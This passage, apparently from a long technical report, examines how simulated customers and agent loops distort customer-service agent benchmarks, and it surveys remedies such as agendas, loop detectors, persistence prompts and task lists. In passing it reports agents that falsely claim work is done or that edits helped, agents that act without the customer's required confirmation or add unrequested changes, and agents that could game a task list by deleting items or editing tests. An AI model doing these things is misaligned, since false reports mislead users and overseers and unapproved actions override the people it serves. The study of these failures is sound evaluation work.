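The simulator writes the customer's message only after that, with the whole stack in its context. In the water bottle example, the address would stay on the stack after the agent had handled the return, so the unfinished goal would still be in context when the simulator was about to end the conversation.

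The agenda is the only repair with a measured effect on early stops. In the shop, premature termination fell from 8.4% with the standard simulator to 6.4%, and incomplete goals fell from 18.5% to 10.6%. The agenda helped more with forgotten goals than with bad timing, which makes sense because a simulator can still remove a goal when it gives consent instead of waiting for the agent to report the result.

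Two simpler alternatives did worse. A simulator that checked its own draft before sending it ended 8.2% of conversations too early, only slightly less than the standard simulator. Another, which kept a written record of its progress but lacked the fixed operations, ended 11.3% too early. Evidently, a record doesn't help much if the simulator maintains it badly.

Qwen3-235B was the judge for all these figures, and it also served as the agent and as one of the simulators. Zheng and colleagues report that its scores agree well with those of human experts, but small differences between simulators should still be interpreted with some caution.

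| Repair | Separately measured effect on early stops |
|---|---|
| Stricter rule, Shi and colleagues | None reported |
| Stricter rule, Palumbo and colleagues | None reported |
| Ending verifier, Shim and colleagues | None reported |
| Agenda, Zheng and colleagues | 8.4% to 6.4% in the shop |

None of these fixes lets the simulated customer check the shop's database. If the agent falsely says "I have updated your address," the message satisfies the stricter rules, and it would probably also pass the verifier and remove the goal from the agenda.

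### What a new simulator does to the scores

Zheng and colleagues kept the agent the same and tried ARGUS with six different models playing the customer. In the shop, the agent's success rate rose with all six, as one might expect from a better simulator, because fewer conversations end unfairly. With Gemma-3-27B as the customer, it went from 32.6% to 53.8%. In the airline, it rose slightly with two of the models and fell with the other four, in one case from 47.2% to 42.4%.

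A likely reason for the drops is that simulator errors can help the agent as well as hurt it, so removing them can lower a score or raise it. A simulated customer may give away information too early, or accept whatever a struggling agent offers. With the older simulators, between 48% and 61% of successful conversations contained at least one simulator error, compared with 34% with ARGUS.

The choice of model to play the user matters at least as much as the simulator's design. Even with the standard simulator, the same agent's success rate in the shop ranged from 32.6% to 56.0%, depending on which of the six models played the customer. In the experiment by Kantharuban and Mueller, GPT-5.2 scored 40% with one simulator and 70% with another. Published differences between competing agents are often much smaller than this 30-point gap.

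Discarding the conversations that the customer spoiled doesn't fix this. Kantharuban and Mueller also calculated success rates after excluding failures caused by the customer or the software. The same agent then scored 53% when Llama 3.1 8B played the customer, 81% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 75% with people. A simulator also affects how hard the conversation is and which mistakes the agent has a chance to make. The three figures exclude different conversations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 53% and 81% is large.

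A comparison within one experiment can still be sound. Palumbo and colleagues report that blocking forbidden actions raised GPT-5.2's airline score from 63.0% to 77.5%. The changed stop rule can't explain this gain, because it applied to both runs. But the 63.0% shouldn't be compared with a score that someone else obtained under the original rule. In the shop, the average gain across three agents was only 1.1 points, so small that a change of simulator between the two runs could easily have produced or hidden it.

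It is less clear whether a new simulator changes the ranking of agents. Kantharuban and Mueller tested only one agent on these tasks and say the question remains open. Judging by the invented numbers above, the ranking could change, because an honest but forgetful agent gains from an attentive customer, while an agent that falsely claims to have finished gains very little.

### Is a hasty or forgetful customer a fault?

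Leaving early can be considered a fault because the simulator's instructions list what the customer wants, and the correct database assumes that the customer asks for all of it. If the simulator leaves before the agent can act, the score doesn't measure the agent's performance. Zheng and colleagues take this view and count every such departure as an error.

One argument for hasty, forgetful simulated users is that real customers can be hasty and forgetful too. The people in the study caused 21% of the failures. In the earbud task, one person was told to choose the cheapest suitable pair among the items in the same order. They asked for the cheapest pair, forgot the restriction, and approved one from elsewhere in the shop. The plain GPT-5.4 Mini simulator kept to the restriction in all three of its attempts. A company that tested its agent only with simulated users this careful would be unprepared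 for real customers.

A simulator can also be unrealistic because it causes too few failures. The plain Gemini simulator caused 9% of failures, well below the 21% for people. When Kantharuban and Mueller used their own method to add personalities learned from real conversations, the figure rose to 15–16%.

But simulated customers can sound human without failing the way humans do. Another method of creating personalities, again with Gemini, scored highest on a test of human-like behaviour, though the test favoured it because its designers had tuned it on the same features. Its customers were still unrealistic. They caused 88% of the failures, and the agent succeeded in only 27% of conversations with them, compared with 61% with people.

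A simulator with roughly the right success rate may still fail on different tasks than people do. GPT-5.4 Mini came within nine points of the human success rate, but it scored 0.56 on a measure of whether the same tasks succeeded and failed, where 1 is perfect agreement. Unrelated results with the same success rates would score about 0.50. A score of 1 isn't a realistic target, because people given the same task also differ from one another, but 0.56 is still poor.

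Simulated customers can be made difficult without invalidating the test. Shim and colleagues built impatient customers who insult and threaten the agent, and others who send half-finished messages or chat about unrelated things. Checks on their simulator ensure that the customer still conveys everything the task requires. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate was 45.5% with cooperative customers, 45.1% with impatient ones and 39.5% with chatty ones. These differences reflect how well the agent handles each type of customer, because it always had the information it needed.

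This seems the better approach for comparing agents. Forgetfulness and haste should be written into the customer's instructions, so that every agent faces them equally, rather than left to the simulator's random lapses. For predicting how an agent will do with the public, the simulator should keep some lapses, at about the rate people have them. That rate is unknown for early stops, because the human figure of 21% covers all kinds of customer error. "yes ###STOP###" is also a poor imitation of a hasty person, because a real shop could still act on the person's yes after they had left.

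## Conversations that loop without progress

Unlike conversations that the user stops early, some continue without progress until they reach the step limit. The two models keep exchanging messages, or the agent keeps calling tools, but the database and the open sub-tasks stay the same.

### Three loops in the water bottle example

In a pleasantry loop, each side answers thanks with thanks:

1. The agent reports the return, the new address and the refund of $54.04, and asks whether the customer needs anything else.
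2. The customer says no, thanks the agent and says goodbye, but leaves out the stop token.
3. The agent replies, "You're welcome, have a great day!"
4. The customer wishes the agent a great day too.
5. The agent thanks the customer for the kind words, and so on.

In a promise loop, the agent announces work that it never starts:

1. The customer asks about the address on the second order.
2. The agent writes, "Let me check that for you, one moment please," without calling a tool.
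3. The customer says that's fine and waits.
4. The agent thanks the customer for their patience and writes that it is still checking.

Without a tool call, nothing happens between these messages.

A lookup loop needs only one model:

1. The agent looks up the second order, and the tool returns the old address and the status "pending".
2. The agent looks up the same order again and gets the same result.
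3. It does so a third time, while the customer waits for a message.

The pleasantry loop here wastes steps after the work is complete. In the promise loop and the lookup loop, the parcel is still going to the wrong address.

### CAMEL and MARG

Pleasantry loops appeared in early experiments where two chat models talked to each other. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, had one copy of GPT-3.5 play a user who gives instructions and another play an assistant who carries them out. They generated 25,000 conversations for their main collection, on tasks such as developing a trading bot. In some of these, the models repeatedly thanked each other or said goodbye. Sometimes they seemed aware of the loop but still couldn't leave it. *CAMEL* also describes "flake replies", in which the assistant writes "I will..." and never follows through.

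Li and colleagues prompted the assistant to end every solution with "Next request", so only the user could finish the conversation. They gave the user a special token for this purpose. They also ended any conversation in which the user gave no instruction for three rounds, which ends an exchange of thanks even if the user omits the token.

As a last resort, conversations were capped at 40 messages to limit how much the models had to read. A model has to read all the earlier messages before writing the next one, so the total reading grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. If each message is 50 tokens long, the models read 2,250 tokens of earlier messages over 10 messages and 39,000 over 40, which is about 17 times as many.

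*MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) describes "unending pleasantries" with GPT-4. In this system, a leader agent coordinates several others to review a scientific paper. Often, when the review was done, the leader thanked the group for its cooperation, the others replied "You're welcome, Agent 0," and the leader thanked them for that. The leader could end the task only by writing something that was not a message to the group, so each thank-you restarted the exchange.

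Agents in these loops usually ended up repeating messages exactly, so D'Arcy and colleagues had the software detect duplicate messages and instruct the agent not to send them again. They also gave agents a fixed string for declining to reply.

Users helped sustain some of the conversations reported as endless loops. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents told to relay each other's messages kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. It later turned out that a user had stepped in every few messages and made them write more.

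### Why neither model has the last word

A chat model usually can't end a conversation by not answering, as a person can, because the software calls it whenever a message arrives and it has to write something. Its training also consists largely of examples in which a message gets a reply, and a likely reply to "goodbye" is another goodbye. In those examples the human decided when to end the conversation, so a model trained as an assistant has had little practice at ending one.

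The τ-bench simulator has a way out, the stop token, but the software ignores ordinary farewells. If the customer says goodbye without the token, the agent gets another turn and the customer must answer again. Suppose the simulator adds the token to each goodbye with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the loop survives k goodbyes is

(1 − p)^k

If the simulator emits the stop token with probability p at each goodbye, 3% of loops continue past five goodbyes when p = 0.5, and 59% do when p = 0.1. The real share may be higher, because each goodbye without the token adds another example to the text that the simulator continues.

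If a test gives 0 to every episode that reaches the step limit, an agent that did everything right can fail because the simulator didn't output the string that ends the conversation. Scoring the final database in those runs and counting the loops separately would avoid this.

Another solution is to separate saying goodbye from hanging up. The simulated caller in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has its own tool for ending the call. It must say a brief goodbye before using the tool, and must never use it in the same turn as an approval or new information. This also helps prevent the user from ending the conversation too early, as in Yusuf's speaker swap.

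### How well simulated users end conversations

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Microsoft researchers Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the human side of a conversation, using 343,951 real chats between people and ChatGPT. They added a special token after the assistant's last reply in each chat so that the models could learn when people leave. They called the larger of their two models UserLM-8b.

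They then tested it on a separate collection of real conversations, checking whether it ended each one where the person had. They measured this with F1, which combines hits, false alarms and misses, as in PM-Bench. UserLM-8b scored 63.5 out of 100. GPT-4o, instructed to write the end token once the user's aim seemed met, scored 1.4, and GPT-4o-mini scored 15.3. If GPT-4o never ended a conversation too early, its score means it identified about 0.7% of the real endings.

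This seems to conflict with the evidence that simulated customers often leave τ-bench conversations too soon. The instructions may explain the difference. A τ-bench customer has a definite list of wants, while the simulators in this test had only a general summary of what the person wanted, with no clear stopping point. People also leave chats for reasons that don't appear in the transcript, so a perfect score is unattainable.

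Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) released a successor, UserLM-2.0, in October, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They ran each simulator on 2,000 tasks, with four conversations per task. The table shows how many conversations the simulator explicitly ended, how many of its turns only repeated earlier information, and how many turns were empty, meaning they conveyed no part of the task.

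| Who plays the user | Conversations ended | Turns that only repeat | Empty turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 82.8% | 33.0% | 4.3% |
| UserLM-8b | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.1% | 35.8% | 14.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.5% | 47.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.8% | 45.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.8% | 57.4% | 12.6% |

The figure for people is 100% by construction, because every recorded conversation ended. The column also doesn't show whether a simulator ended a conversation at the right moment. Qwen3.5-9B ended more conversations than UserLM-2.0 but conveyed less of the task on average, so it may have ended some of them too early.

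GPT-5.6 Sol failed to end half of its conversations, but few of its turns can have been bare pleasantries. Only 3.6% of its turns were empty, and a bare "thank you" would count as empty because it conveys no part of the task. It was much more likely to repeat something it had already said. The older UserLM-8b had far more empty turns and ended few conversations here, despite its good F1 score. It is probably easier to recognise the end of a conversation that a person has steered than to steer one to an end.

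UserLM-2.0 owes much of its improvement to a specific reward during training. The simulator gained 0.2 for ending after it had conveyed the whole task, lost 0.2 for ending earlier, and got nothing for never ending. If q is the chance that it has conveyed everything, ending is worth

0.2q − 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2(2q − 1)

on average, which is positive only when q is above one half. When Gul and colleagues left this reward out, the simulator ended only 32.6% of conversations, fewer than the 62.5% before reinforcement learning began. It still conveyed 90.4% of the task on average. The remaining rewards gave it little reason to leave once it had conveyed everything.

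These are chatbot conversations without tools or a database, so the percentages may not carry over to a shop.

### How long a user should wait

A simulated customer that waits patiently can prolong a loop in which the agent only repeats its promise. The stricter stop rule from Palumbo and colleagues requires the customer to keep waiting in this situation.

Other tests limit the user's patience, but they set very different limits:

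- In *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), which tests map assistants, the simulated user gives up if the agent replies only "Hold on" or "Planning...". It may also leave after two consecutive turns without new information.
- In *τ-Voice* (2026), the simulated caller asks a silent agent for updates and hangs up after two unanswered check-ins.
- In *EVA-Bench*, the caller can hang up after at least five consecutive turns without progress.

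Having the customer leave at the first "Hold on" seems too strict for a shop conversation. An agent that writes "one moment" can still call the tool on its next turn, and many probably would. Waiting uses one more customer message, whereas leaving makes the whole run fail.

*MapSatisfyBench* also has a rule that would prevent most pleasantry loops. If the agent's reply is only a factual statement or a greeting, with no guiding question, the user treats the conversation as finished. But in the water bottle example, an agent might write "Your return has been processed" before turning to the address, and the rule would end the conversation with the address still wrong.

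### Repeated lookups after losing past messages

An agent may repeat a lookup because it no longer has the result. A November 2026 experiment in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) deliberately created this situation. Before each reply, the software removed all the agent's past messages, including the results of its tool calls, but kept the customer's messages. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 each attempted 19 telephone tasks from τ²-bench three times.

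One of the 171 runs crashed, and none of the others succeeded. The agents repeated their lookups until they reached the step limit. When given their full history, the same models succeeded in 68–79% of runs.

If an agent looks up an order and the software then deletes both the call and the result, the agent's input is the same as it was before the lookup, so it will probably repeat the lookup.

Deleting past messages doesn't harm every task. On a selection of hard problems from the tests by Laban and Hayashi, where the user's messages together contain the whole task, GPT-5.4 improved from 60.4% to 74.5% without its own earlier replies. The telephone agents, however, needed the record of what they had found and done. A gentler method, which rebuilt the history and tried to carry forward the known state of the phone, scored 58–72%. That fits this explanation, but the method also changed the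 history at most three times per conversation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of restoring the record.

The experiment shows that missing memory is enough to cause loops, but not that it causes ordinary ones, since most agents keep their history. One of the researchers read 11 failed runs by GPT-5-mini with its full history and found only one repetitive loop. That run was labeled "context pollution", meaning that the agent's own earlier messages had misled it. An agent can therefore get stuck even with its memory intact, perhaps because a history full of repeated calls makes another one more likely.

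### Agent programs without a limit

Benchmarks have step limits, but some published agent programs don't. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, where pleasantry loops arise.

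In many of these programs, the exit depends on the model. A typical loop runs until the model replies without a tool call, which usually happens, but nothing guarantees it. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no maximum number of attempts. A limit on each of an agent's runs also doesn't limit the total if an outer loop keeps restarting the agent.

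About 0.7% of the scanned projects are affected. Hou and colleagues examined code rather than conversations, so this figure doesn't measure how often loops actually occur. They also excluded loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the messages, such as an agent saying goodbye 40 times before hitting a limit.

### A loop detector

A step limit eventually stops any loop, but it can also cut off a long, productive conversation. A detector can instead check for repetition and lack of progress together. The design below combines the duplicate check from *MARG* with methods listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It assumes the software has a reliable list of open sub-tasks. The thresholds are examples.

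1. After each turn, store the message, or the tool call together with its result, and a fingerprint of the database.
2. Check for progress. A turn makes progress if it completes a sub-task, puts the database into a state not seen before, or brings in new information from a tool or the customer.
3. Count the turns since the last progress. If there are fewer than four, carry on.
4. From four turns on, compare recent messages and calls with earlier ones. Report a loop if two are identical or nearly so. After eight turns without progress, report one even without a match.
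5. If no sub-task is open, stop the episode and record the work as complete.
6. If a sub-task is open and this is the first report, remind the agent what remains and what it has been repeating. Then restart the count.
7. On the second report, hand the customer to a human with a list of what is done and what isn't. If a hand-off isn't possible, stop and record a loop.

A program can find near-identical messages by converting each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how closely two vectors point in the same direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests counting two messages as near-identical when their similarity is above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

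| Loop | What the detector finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantries | Similar messages, nothing open | Stops the episode |
| Promises | No tool calls, address still open | Reminds the agent to call the tool |
| Lookups | Same call and result, address still open | Reminds the agent and repeats the stored result |

A reminder to the agent changes what a benchmark score measures, whether it comes from a loop detector or an attentive customer. Evaluators could log the loop without intervening, or report results with and without the detector.

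### Changes that aren't progress

Comparing messages isn't enough to detect a stalled loop, because an agent can produce something new every time and still make no progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a website to attract more signups from simulated visitors. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. In one run, three edits raised signups from 33 to 104, and three more, each different and plausible, lowered them to 91.

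A stronger model that judged the edits without seeing the signup figures did little better, since 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse. On another task, where the page itself showed whether it met the requirements, the same judge accepted no useless changes. The pilot was small, with three runs per arrangement, but the difference matters for the detector. A shop request is more like the second task, because the software can check whether the address is right. For an open-ended goal, step 2 would need an outside measure such as signups, because a new database state may be worse than the old one.

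### False alarms

Repetition is often legitimate. About a third of the human turns measured by Gul and colleagues only repeated earlier information, so a detector that reacted to repetition alone would interrupt many ordinary customers. Other cases are harder to separate from loops:

- An agent waiting for a payment to clear may have to check its status several times and get the same answer.
- A phone with two faults still has no signal after the first repair. The second reading of the status bar matches the first, although the repair has changed the phone's settings. The fingerprint must therefore cover the phone as well as the company's database.
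- An agent correcting the address on six orders sends six nearly identical requests for confirmation. Each completed change resets the count, which should prevent an alarm.
- A customer may keep demanding something that the policy forbids. The agent is right to keep refusing, and nothing in the database should change.

The detector can also miss loops. If a customer and an agent keep rewording their thanks, every pair of messages may fall below the similarity threshold, and the detector then won't catch the loop until the eighth turn.

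As with false successes, many alarms will be wrong if loops are rare. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a loop, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of normal conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 90 with loops and 198 without, so only 31% of its alarms would be correct. An unnecessary reminder adds one message, while an unnecessary stop can leave the address uncorrected, so the detector should try the reminder first when a sub-task is open.

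## Instructions and task lists that keep the agent working

The easiest remedy for an agent that stops too early is to add a sentence to its prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* (April 2025) recommends giving every agent a persistence instruction, "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". OpenAI says this is meant to stop the model from handing control back to the user too soon.

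OpenAI recommends combining an instruction to keep working with two other reminders, one to look things up with tools instead of guessing and an optional one to plan before each tool call. With all three in the prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose by "close to 20%" on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software.

That figure doesn't show what the persistence instruction does by itself. OpenAI gives a separate figure for planning (4%) but none for persistence, and subtracting the 4% from the 20% wouldn't isolate it, because the effects of the reminders may overlap. The 20% could also be either relative or in percentage points. OpenAI's best score was 55%, so the score without reminders could have been about 46% or about 35%.

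The result may not carry over to customer service either. In the coding test, nobody is there to answer an agent that stops to ask a question, so handing back control is nearly always a mistake. In the shop, the agent has to hand back control before every change because the policy requires the customer's approval.

The longer prompt behind OpenAI's best score also requires a model that announces a tool call to "ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn". This is meant to prevent an agent from ending its own loop by writing "next I will fix the address" without making the call.

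### What the newer guides recommend

Later models still needed the advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) acknowledges that GPT-5.1 may end long tasks before reaching a complete solution, but says a prompt can change this. The suggested prompt tells the model not to stop at analysis or partial fixes.

The guide also includes a line from the prompt OpenAI used for τ-bench, which requires the agent to be ready for several requests and to "only finish the call once the user has confirmed they're done". Published τ-bench scores may therefore include the benefit of a persistence instruction. However, this instruction relies on the customer to notice anything missing, which Mei Patel failed to do.

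OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the current guide in December 2026, still includes a prompt to keep the model from ending its turn before the task is complete. Under this prompt, the model should account for every part of the request and take the next step itself instead of ending with a plan or a suggestion. When a detail is unclear, it should make a reasonable, reversible assumption, state it and continue. Permission to make assumptions may matter more than the instruction to continue. In Wang and colleagues' reminder experiment, telling stalled agents to continue helped only once they could fill in missing details themselves.

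Anthropic gives similar advice in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, which says the model sometimes describes the next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. The recommended prompt tells the model to reread its last paragraph before ending a turn and, if that paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise, to do the work right away. The newer *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also has a section on turns that end before the work is done.

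In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) advises users to give the model the whole task at once, describe what "done" looks like, and say when it should stop and ask.

None of these newer guides reports how many early stops the instructions prevent, so a developer can't tell from them whether to expect a large or small effect. The companies presumably tested the wording, and both still recommend it for their newest models.

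### When the agent should stop anyway

An agent strongly instructed to continue may do things the customer never approved. The GPT-5.1 guide instructs the model to be "extremely biased for action". If the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, it should also do x. If a customer in the shop asked whether it makes sense to return the water bottle, an agent following this rule would return it. Since the policy allows only one return per order, the customer couldn't then return anything else from that order.

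The prompts for GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 include explicit exceptions, which are much alike:

| Reason to stop | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| The next action is destructive or irreversible | The order allows only one return |
| The scope of the task has changed | The customer now talks about closing the account |
| The agent has hit a real block | The second order has already shipped |
| Only the user can decide | The refund could go to either of two cards |

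Almost every change in the shop requires confirmation, so a persistence instruction there mostly affects what the agent does between confirmations. It should keep the agent from ending the conversation before the address is changed, but the agent still has to ask before changing it.

Anthropic's prompt needs particular care in customer service. It begins by telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions mid-task, and Anthropic attributes much of the prompt's effect to that sentence. The sentence is false when a customer is in the conversation, and an agent relying on it might act without the customer's required confirmation. Anthropic suggests adding a list of the confirmations that a product needs.

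Anthropic warns that the same prompt can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. If a customer with two pending orders wants to "fix the address on my order", asking which one they mean takes only one message and avoids sending a parcel to the wrong house. As a compromise, Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest first doing everything that doesn't depend on the answer. In the water bottle example, the agent could process the return while it waits for the new house number. OpenAI supports this with a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue working.

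Another risk is unrequested work. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or extends features that the task didn't mention. Anthropic found that explicitly telling the model to leave out such extras substantially reduced them, with no measurable change in task success. At least with this model, developers can therefore ask the agent to finish everything in the task without adding to it.

Extra checking also takes time and money, and not every model benefits from being told to do it. OpenAI recommends asking GPT-6.2 to verify its work and suggests a higher reasoning setting for long tasks. But Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to delete verification instructions for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and will check too much if the instructions stay in.

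### How a task list works

A task list specifies the work that an agent must finish, whereas a persistence instruction to finish everything leaves the agent to work out what "everything" includes. In the GPT-5.1 guide, OpenAI recommends a planning tool in which the model records two to five milestones and keeps their status up to date. Before ending its turn, the model must complete each milestone, or cancel or defer it and give a reason.

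For a customer conversation, the procedure could look like this:

1. Extract the sub-tasks from the customer's message, and write down for each what would show that it is done.
2. Store the list outside the conversation, in a file or a database, so that it survives if the software shortens the history.
3. After each new message from the customer, add new requests and cancel the ones the customer has withdrawn.
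4. Mark an item done only after a tool result confirms it. A plan or a promise doesn't count.
5. Before any closing message, reread the list. If an item is open, do it, ask the customer for what is missing, or explain why it can't be done.

Suppose the agent in the water bottle example has just processed the return and is about to ask whether there is anything else. Its list looks like this:

| Sub-task | Evidence that it is done | Status |
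|---|---|---|
| Return the bottle | The return tool reports success | Done |
| Correct the address on the second order | The address tool shows the new address | Open |
| State the refund amount | A message to the customer contains $54.04 | Open |

Rereading the list reminds the agent of the address when it would otherwise close the conversation. The agent changes the address and states both results and the refund amount before asking whether the customer needs anything else. No tool result can confirm the amount, so the software has to look for it in the agent's messages.

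The agent can still ignore the list or mark an item done without evidence. A list alone also isn't enough, judging by Liu and Gabriel's memory test, where a written to-do list raised the average score by less than three points. The conditions for marking items done and the reread before finishing probably matter more than the list.

### Where extraction misses "all my orders"

A task list only helps the agent remember the items on it. If the customer wants the address corrected on "all my orders", step 1 might produce a single item, "correct the order address". The agent corrects one order, sees the tool confirm the change, and marks the item done. Every step has worked as intended, but the other parcels still go to the old address.

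A better first item would be "find every pending order with the old address". Once it has opened them all, the agent replaces that item with a separate item for each order that needs the change.

Even this wouldn't reliably have helped Mei Patel. She mentioned only her user address and one order address, so her list would have had two items, both of which the agent completed. A list might even make such an agent more confident that it had finished.

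### Requirement graphs for agents that operate a phone

*From Interaction to Capability* (Chen, Li and Qin, 2026) tests some of these ideas on agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. The agents perform tasks such as reading a meeting time in an email, creating a calendar event and notifying the participants. At the start of each task, a language model turns the instruction into a graph of requirements. Each requirement has a rule for what counts as evidence and links to the requirements that supply its inputs.

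A requirement's status changes from unresolved to established only when the screen confirms it. Text in a form counts as a draft, and tapping "Save" counts as an attempt, until an appropriate confirmation on the screen shows that the event was saved.

The graph also shows what the agent can do next. Let K be the set of established requirements, U the unresolved ones, and P(q) the requirements that supply the inputs for q. The requirements that are ready are

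F = { q in U : every member of P(q) is in K, and any condition on q holds }

In the water bottle example, the refund amount depends on the return because the return tool supplies the figure. The address change depends on neither, so it is in F from the start until the agent makes it. The same structure could represent the shop's rule that an address change must come before a change of items, by making the address change a prerequisite of the item change.

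For collections such as "all my orders", the system keeps the list of items it has seen separate from evidence that it has covered the whole requested range. Seeing one corrected order therefore doesn't show that the requirement is met.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 117 phone tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark, with the same model (Qwen3-VL-32B) and a limit of 50 steps throughout. The model alone solved 12.0% of the tasks (14). With the graph and its record of progress, it solved 28.2% (33). Adding saved screenshots and operations learned from earlier tasks raised the success rate to 34.2%.

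This effect is large, but much of it may have little to do with early stopping. The phone agent sees only its recent history, so the record also preserves facts such as the meeting time. After ten further steps, 95.1% of the tracked values were still in the record, while only 57.6% were on the screen or in the recent text. The study has no count of early stops. A shop agent that can see its whole conversation would probably gain less from the record.

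A simple list may do almost as well as a graph. In one comparison, researchers kept the facts and the open requirements but removed the links between them, and the agent used the right value in 12 of 18 cases, down from 14 with the links. The cases came from only five tasks, so a difference of two cases means very little.

The method's extra model calls made up only 1.7% of all the text processed in a typical run. Agents with the graph alone took 23.4 steps on average, but there is no matching figure for the model without it, so the change in steps is unknown.

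### State machines in the τ-bench shop

*The Art of Tool Interface Design* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Thinker, an agent for the τ-bench shop. Thinker gets much of its guidance from state machines, small programs that record which stage a process has reached and allow only certain next steps.

When the agent first calls a tool that would change an order, the program checks whether the change is allowed and returns a confirmation message for the customer. The program makes the change only after the customer says yes and the agent moves the process to its next state. Unfinished processes stay in the text that the model reads on every turn, so they work as a partial task list. The list omits any change the agent forgets to start, such as an address change.

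One of the state machines prompts the agent about a part of the task it may have missed. Before the state machine changes the items in a pending order, its confirmation message includes a question about whether the customer needs a new address, because the shop wouldn't allow an address change afterwards. This would remind the agent of a forgotten address change in the jigsaw order, but not in an order it isn't working on.

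With GPT-4o, Thinker raised the success rate from 68.3% to 82.6%. With Llama 3.1 405B, it went from 49.6% to 81.9%. Wu and colleagues added the components one after another and averaged five runs each time:

| Addition | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Several tool calls at once | +3.4 points | +1.0 |
| Search tools that use a language model | +0.1 | +10.3 |
| Better lookup tools | −0.1 | +1.4 |
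| State machines | +8.6 | +15.6 |
| Shorter context and prompt changes | +2.3 | +4.0 |

The gains from the state machines are much larger than the variation between runs. The 3.4-point gain from making several tool calls at once might be partly luck. Wu and colleagues added that feature with requests like "change address for all my pending orders" in mind. None of the figures separate early stops from other failures, such as changing an order without confirmation or choosing the wrong product.

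The simulated customer in these tests also keeps a kind of task list. Before each reply, it writes down which of its instructions are still unfulfilled, and this alone raised the success rate by almost two points with each model. The comparison is fair because the customer was the same with and without Thinker. However, it may have helped forgetful agents succeed in both conditions.

Some of the remaining failures could not be fixed by any list on the agent's side. Wu and colleagues blame the simulated customer for many of them, including a failed run of Mei Patel's task.

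- Isabella Johansson asked to return a "bed", among other things. Her orders contained only a pet bed. When the agent asked for details, she had none and told it to go on with the rest, so the bed dropped out of the request. A list would have recorded it as withdrawn by the customer. The agent could still have asked whether she meant the pet bed.
- Noah Patel wanted to remove some items from an order, which the shop doesn't allow. The agent transferred him to a human, which ended the episode before he could ask for a change to the address in his profile. That ending was premature, but the agent had no way to list a request it hadn't heard. Asking "is there anything else?" before the transfer would probably have saved the run.

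### Inserting a reminder into the agent's reasoning

Another approach is to supply the agent with reasoning when a problem arises, as in Reasoning Inception, or ReIn (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026). A second language model checks the conversation for certain known problems. If it finds one, it writes a short piece of reasoning with a plan for dealing with the problem, and the software adds this to the agent's context before the agent acts. The agent's own prompt and training stay the same.

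The researchers tested ReIn on problems other than early stopping. They rewrote the openings of 98 τ-bench conversations so that the customer made either an ambiguous request or one that the company couldn't fulfil. For an ambiguous request, the agent had to file an internal report and still satisfy the customer. For an impossible one, it had to transfer the customer to a human.

ReIn improved the success rate for every combination of models in the main tests. Without it, agents scored close to zero on ambiguous requests and about 20% on impossible ones. The near-zero score makes the benefit look larger than it is, because the original instructions never mention an internal report, so an agent could hardly have known to file one.

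In a fairer comparison, putting the recovery instructions in the agent's permanent prompt also helped, but less than ReIn did. If the same holds for early stopping, which this study didn't test, a reminder just before the closing message that the address is still open should work better than a general persistence instruction at the top of the prompt.

The inserted plan worked only when it involved a tool. When Kim and colleagues tried to make the agent begin its reply with an apology, the success rate was 0%, because the agent followed its original prompt and ignored the inserted text. A reminder to state the refund amount might therefore fail where a reminder to change the address succeeds, because only the address change has a matching tool. The agents in these tests were Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may treat inserted text differently.

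### Feature lists for long coding projects

In a shop conversation, a three-item list guards against a lapse of attention. Coding projects can run for hours and exceed what the model can read at once, so the software has to start new sessions that have no memory of the earlier ones. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that this caused early stopping in Anthropic's coding experiments, where a later session would find a lot of working code and wrongly declare the whole project finished.

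Anthropic addressed this by having an initial agent write the task list before any coding began. That agent turned the request into a file of required features, often more than 200, and set up a progress log and a script for starting the program. Anthropic says a coding agent then implemented one feature at a time and left notes for the next session. In a new session, the agent could judge progress by comparing the code with the feature file rather than by how finished the project looked.

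Initial extraction matters even more here than in the shop, because a feature missing from the file may stay missing through every later session. An agent that can shorten its own list can also finish it easily by deleting items. In its sample prompts for long projects, Anthropic warns the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable.

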